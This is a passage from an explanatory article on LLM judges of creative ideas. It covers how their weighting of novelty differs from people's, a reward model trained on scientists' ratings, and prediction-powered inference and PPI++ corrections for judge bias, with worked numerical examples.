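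The second study linked these standards to actual ratings. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast, which each counted 20 features as important, had correlations of 0.52 and 0.49 with the human ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which counted 12 and 11, both had correlations of 0.41. The study included only six models, so another difference between them could explain this pattern.

The third study changed the product information instead of the judge. The researchers described 15 products to 1,195 people and the six LLMs, sometimes adding a sentence about the product's context, such as its brand or how fashionable it was. The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points and the LLMs' by 0.01. A judge-human gap could therefore shrink by about 0.17 points just because people were given information that barely affected the judge's ratings. The study can't show how large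 the gap was, because the researchers subtracted each group's average from its ratings before comparing the groups.

Giving novelty more weight than usefulness doesn't by itself lead to high scores, because the effect is small and its direction depends on the idea. Suppose people and a judge agree that an idea deserves 6 for novelty and 4 for usefulness. Its overall score is 5.0 with equal weights and 5.2 with weights of 6.07 for novelty and 4.13 for usefulness. If the idea instead deserved 4 for novelty and 6 for usefulness, the same unequal weights would lower its score from 5.0 to 4.8.

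Different weights also can't explain a gap on novelty or feasibility when the rubric scores each one separately. The LLMs rated feasibility low in importance to creativity, which doesn't show how feasible they thought any particular idea was. Different weights better explain disagreements about overall quality, where a judge might give an original idea a high score even if it is impractical.

### Missing expert taste

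Perhaps LLM judges haven't learned what experts in a field consider a good idea. If so, training on expert ratings should help. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on the ratings from their survey of scientists. The resulting reward model gives each hypothesis separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true.

The model learned from pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. If it gives hypotheses *i* and *j* the numbers $r_i$ and $r_j$, it predicts that the scientist prefers *i* with probability

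$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

A lead of 0.8 means a probability of 69%. Training adjusts the numbers to make the scientists' actual preferences more likely, and an extra term favors a bigger lead where the scientist's ratings were further apart.

The table shows how often several evaluators agreed with scientists about new pairs. The trained models' figures cover one field each, while the others cover all fields.

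| Evaluator | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork reward model (general-purpose) | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, choosing directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |

Training on biologists' ratings improved accuracy by about eight percentage points on novelty, six on probability and three on feasibility, compared with judges that chose directly between hypotheses. This is a fairer comparison than the one Bao and colleagues emphasise, with judges that scored each hypothesis separately, because ties made those judges look worse than they were.

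The gain on novelty suggests that untrained judges lack something they can learn from expert ratings. Training on a field's own data also requires many ratings. Chemistry supplied only 3% of the papers, and the model trained on chemists' ratings alone was right on 48% of the feasibility pairs.

Along with the scientists' expertise, the model may have learned their biases, such as their tendency to rate hypotheses like their own as less novel. It also learned only from LLM-written hypotheses, so it might not work as well on ideas from people.

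The reward model can't show whether a judge is lenient on average, because its predictions depend only on the differences between the numbers it assigns. Adding two to every number would leave the predictions unchanged. This helps in training, because a strict scientist and a generous one who prefer the same hypothesis give the model the same information. But it also means the numbers have no fixed position on the nine-point scale, so researchers would still need some human scores to convert them into scores that match people's on average.

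### Correcting a judge's average

Stricter prompts can lower a judge's scores, and panels of judges can average out errors the judges don't share, but neither method shows how far the resulting scores are from the scores people would have given. Prediction-powered inference estimates that difference using human scores for a random sample of the same ideas.

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 ideas an average score of 6.4. People score 100 of those ideas, chosen at random. On these 100, the judge averages 6.5 and people average 5.1, so people are 1.4 points lower. Adding this difference to the judge's overall average gives

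$$\hat\theta=\bar J_{\text{all}}+(\bar H_{\text{labelled}}-\bar J_{\text{labelled}})=6.4+(5.1-6.5)=5.0$$

where $\hat\theta$ estimates the average that people would have given all 1,000 ideas.

The people's average of 5.1 would be a reasonable estimate on its own. But the judge gave the 100 labelled ideas 6.5 instead of 6.4, which indicates that they were slightly better than the rest, so the estimate drops by 0.1.

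The judge doesn't have to be equally lenient about every idea. Even if it compresses the scale, the random sample will include weak and strong ideas in about the right proportions, so the average difference will still be right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate for yes-or-no judgments has no bias at any sample size. The same argument applies to average scores.

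The sample has to be random. If people labelled only the ideas that the judge scored highest, the difference between their scores and the judge's would reflect the judge's errors on those ideas, and applying it to all 1,000 would give the wrong average. Choosing ideas because they are convenient to label, or only from the easiest topics, causes the same problem.

Very small samples are also risky. Arawjo built a statistics tool that doesn't report results with fewer than 15 human labels. Even with 15 labels, if the gaps between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correction could easily be off by 0.8 points in either direction.

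### How much the judge adds

If the judge's scores correlate only weakly with people's, subtracting its average can add more noise than it removes. In the example, suppose both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and correlate at 0.35. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 0.17, compared with 0.15 for the 100 human scores alone.

An improved version called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

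$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar H_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{all}}-\bar J_{\text{labelled}})$$

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The method chooses the weight from the labelled ideas, so that an uninformative judge has little influence. With the best weight, the labels are worth as much as a larger number of human labels without a judge. If ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores, *n* the number of labelled ideas and *N* the number of ideas in total, that number is

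$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

For 100 labels and 1,000 ideas, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation between judge and people | Variance explained (ρ²) | 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 112 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 129 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 156 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 236 |

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers it too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. The three judges that Bao and colleagues tested never had a correlation with scientists above 0.35, which is a ρ² of about 0.12, so all three fall below the lower limit. With judges like these, 900 extra judge scores would be worth about 12 more human ones. The corrected average would be trustworthy, but almost entirely because people had scored 100 ideas.

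If several people rated each labelled idea, the human scores would be less noisy, which would raise the correlation. But reviewers' time might be better used to label more ideas.

The correction also works with statistical tests. Arawjo adapted nine common tests, including rank-based ones, and tried each in 2,046 simulated settings with no real effect. With random labels, the corrected tests gave false positives close to the intended 5% of the time, even when the judge had several biases at once.

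When the judge changes, Fiedler notes, researchers can run the new judge on the same labelled items and calculate a new correction without collecting more human labels. They can't reuse the labels when the generation method changes, because people haven't labelled the new method's ideas.

### Why each method needs its own correction

Applying the same correction to every idea can make the overall average right but still rank the wrong method first. Suppose half of the 1,000 ideas in the example came from a new method and half from a baseline, and people labelled 50 from each.

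| | New method | Baseline | All ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, all ideas | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Judge's average, labelled ideas | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| People's average, labelled ideas | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| After one shared correction | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| After separate corrections | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The judge scores the new method's ideas 1.9 points higher than people do, and the baseline's 0.9 points higher. Subtracting the average gap of 1.4 from both still leaves the new method one point ahead, although people scored the two methods the same. Subtracting each method's own gap removes this false lead.

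Separate corrections are less precise because each uses half the labels. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods extends about 0.6 points on either side of zero. The corrected scores would rule out a one-point lead but not a half-point lead.

The reversal that Fiedler found on biology questions came from a shared correction. The table adds separate corrections and a second subject, mathematics. It shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B, as a share of the questions, with Mistral Large as the judge.

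| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −0.046 | −0.127 |
| Shared correction | −0.089 | −0.330 |
| Separate corrections (PPI++) | −0.009 | +0.149 |

The shared correction, which divides by a measure of the judge's accuracy, gave less accurate results than no correction in both subjects. In biology it put Gemma 33 percentage points behind when it was about five ahead. Separate corrections came close in mathematics and identified the right leader in biology, but made the lead three times too large. The 95% interval in biology ran from 5.9 to 23.7 percentage points and did not include the true value. Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when a judge is as poor as this one was on Gemma's biology answers.

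### What a corrected average can't repair

Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ideas in the same order, so it can't correct a judge like Judge C in the five-idea example. Subtracting a different amount for each method can change the order of ideas from different methods, but not the order of ideas from the same method.

This matters when people use a judge to choose which ideas to pursue. If its scores correlate with people's at 0.35 and both follow a normal distribution, the judge's top tenth will contain only about a quarter of the ideas in people's top tenth. Correcting the judge's average score, even perfectly, wouldn't help find the other three-quarters. People who review the judge's shortlist can remove weak ideas from it, but they can't recover the good ones it left out.

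The corrected score also estimates the average these particular people would have given, so it includes any error they share. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, for example, the first reviewers overrated LLM ideas.

Correcting an average and improving a ranking can work together, however. PPI++ uses only the difference between a judge's average on all the ideas and its average on the labelled ones, so the starting point of the judge's scale doesn't matter. The numbers from a reward model like the one Bao and colleagues trained would therefore work as well as ordinary scores. If they correlated more closely with people's ratings, they would improve the choice of individual ideas and also make the corrected average more precise for the same number of human labels.
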